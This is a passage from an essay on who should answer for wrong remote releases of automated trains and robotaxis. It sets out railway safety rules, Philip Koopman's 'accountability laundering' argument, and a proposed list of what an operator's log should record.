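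The company can justify a risk by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. Under the regulation, a reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions and interfaces to the system being assessed, and work under similar operational and environmental conditions.

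Human drivers are the obvious reference, and the simulator measurements of their reactions can be used for the comparison. The comparison is weak for a release after a stop, however, because a driver in the cab can climb down and walk to the sheeting, while a remote operator depends on a different interface. If a new system differs from its reference, the company has to show that the new system is at least as safe, using either another reference system or one of the other two methods. The company therefore needs evidence of how often remote operators wrongly release trains, but nobody has yet published such a figure.

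The regulation also does not let a company rely on the operator to remedy every problem. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy, while the strictest safety level for railway functions tolerates fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. These figures measure different things, but they can be roughly converted. If a train meets an obstacle every 1,000 hours and its detector misses 1% of them, it has a dangerous miss every 100,000 hours, a thousand times the limit. An operator who only answers requests cannot reduce the number of these misses. The Alstom engineers conclude that AI is not currently used where an error about an obstacle on the rails could kill people.

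### Koopman's argument about accountability

These rules determine what operators may do, but not who should be responsible for a wrong release. Robotaxi companies generally maintain that remote assistants have no safety role because the software does the driving and can reject bad advice. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist, argues against this position in his slides *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026).

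He argues that a remote assistant whose answer changes the vehicle's behaviour has taken part in the decision, and so has a safety role whatever their job description says. Remote assistance differs from phoning a friend, the comparison companies like to make, because a person who asks for help remains accountable for what they do with the answer, while a machine cannot be accountable for anything.

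If the assistant has no safety role and the software is "responsible", nobody answers for the harm. Koopman calls this "accountability laundering". His example is surgery by a partly automated robot, in which a remote operator gives dangerous input, something goes wrong, and the AI in the robot arm gets the blame. He also disputes the claim that the computer rejects bad advice, because it apparently did not do so for school buses.

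Koopman argues that where a human driver would be accountable, the assistant and the employer should be too, but only as far as they avoidably contributed to the harm. He also expects companies to feel pressure to use cheap call centres. Distance raises practical questions, such as whether the police can test an operator for alcohol and whether holding an operator in another country accountable would require extradition.

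The weakest step in the argument is to conclude that an accountable assistant is needed because a machine cannot be accountable. The company that built or runs the machine can be accountable whether or not the assistant is, and a law could hold it liable for every wrong release, whoever pressed the button. Compensation for victims mostly works this way already. The German ordinance, for example, requires liability insurance to register the vehicle. Koopman's point is stronger against companies that use the assistant's lack of a safety role as a reason not to train, license or supervise assistants properly.

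### The case for holding the operator responsible

Others would hold the person who gives the release responsible. Someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to look before pressing "go", and responsibility is less likely to get lost in a chain of suppliers if it rests with a named person rather than "the system". On railways, a dispatcher who orders a train past a failed signal has long been answerable for that order. German law likewise requires the technical supervisor to be a natural person.

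The comparison with the dispatcher holds only if the operator has similar control over the decision. A dispatcher follows a written procedure with prescribed checks and can refuse without a timer running. A remote operator may have an old picture, two possible answers and six waiting vehicles, all conditions set by the company. Punishing the operator for the result would leave those conditions in place for the next shift. It would also encourage operators to hide near misses that the control centre needs to know about.

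Responsibility should therefore follow control. The company should be responsible by default for a wrong release, because it decides what operators see, how long they have to look and which replies they can give. Operators should be responsible for disregarding evidence on the screen if they had time to examine it and a way to refuse. An operator who released the train with the raised middle of the sheeting in plain view, no queue and a working "Cannot tell" button is partly at fault, but one who saw a 40-second-old image with no timestamp is not. In cases between these, a court can divide the blame, but only if someone recorded what was on the screen.

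### What the log has to contain

The German ordinance requires a record of 13 kinds of data, including the vehicle's position and speed, the weather, the delay and bandwidth of the radio link, the number and times of releases, and every command sent to the vehicle from outside. This record can establish that a supervisor released a manoeuvre and when, but it need not include what the supervisor's screen displayed just before the release, or for how long. A separate duty to document the investigation of a stop produces the supervisor's own account, which is useful but may be influenced by hindsight.

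A log that allows someone to judge the decision needs at least the following:

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The screen as the operator saw it | Compressed video, overlays, image age 2 seconds | Whether the evidence was visible |
| The request and possible replies | "Continue at 5 km/h?" with five buttons | Whether the operator could refuse or express doubt |
| The system's own assessment | "Sheeting", earlier "person" for four seconds | Whether the operator released or overruled, and what the screen left out |
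| Times | Display 22:13:21, answer 22:14:07 | Whether there was time to check |
| Further checks | Left-side view opened, no call to the crew | Which claims the operator tested |
| The answer and earlier answers | "Go", after a colleague's "Stay" at 22:09 | Whether a refusal got lost |
| Working conditions | Six vehicles waiting, seventh hour of the shift | Whether staffing contributed |
| What happened next | Train moved at 22:14:09, object was plastic | Whether the answer was right |

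The screen recording is the entry that companies are most likely to leave out, and the hardest to reconstruct. The vehicle's original camera images cannot replace it, because the operator may have seen a blurred version with a box drawn over the critical spot. Two minutes of video at 5 megabits per second take up 75 megabytes, so storage space is hardly an obstacle. The published account of the Austin case does not include a record of what the operator saw, so readers cannot tell whether the image was poor or the operator looked at it carelessly.

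Even a complete log showing 46 seconds between display and answer cannot prove that the operator spent them looking at the track. If managers treat short times as negligence, operators will learn to wait before pressing "go". A fairer test is to show the recorded screen, mixed in with ordinary cases, to, say, 20 other operators who do not know the outcome. If 12 of them also release the train, the fault is more likely in the display than with the operator. If only one does, the original operator probably missed something a competent colleague would have noticed.

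The log should also include releases that ended well. Without them, an investigator can't tell whether the operator behaved unusually on the day of the accident or had already been approving every request in four seconds for a year without consequences.

It also matters who holds the log, since that company may be the one at fault. The German bill in the version of the Bundesrat (2021), the chamber that represents the federal states, requires the manufacturer to equip the vehicle so that its keeper can store the required data. An expert statement to a committee of the Deutscher Bundestag called for a neutral body that could demand an update, or have a vehicle deactivated or its operating permit withdrawn, if it found a safety hazard. Such a body could hardly act on wrong releases without access to the logs. The ordinance gives access to the federal motor authority and the authority that approves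 the operating area, and only to check compliance with the vehicle's permits. An accident investigator, an injured pedestrian or an operator who wants to show that the picture was useless would have to get the recording by another legal route.
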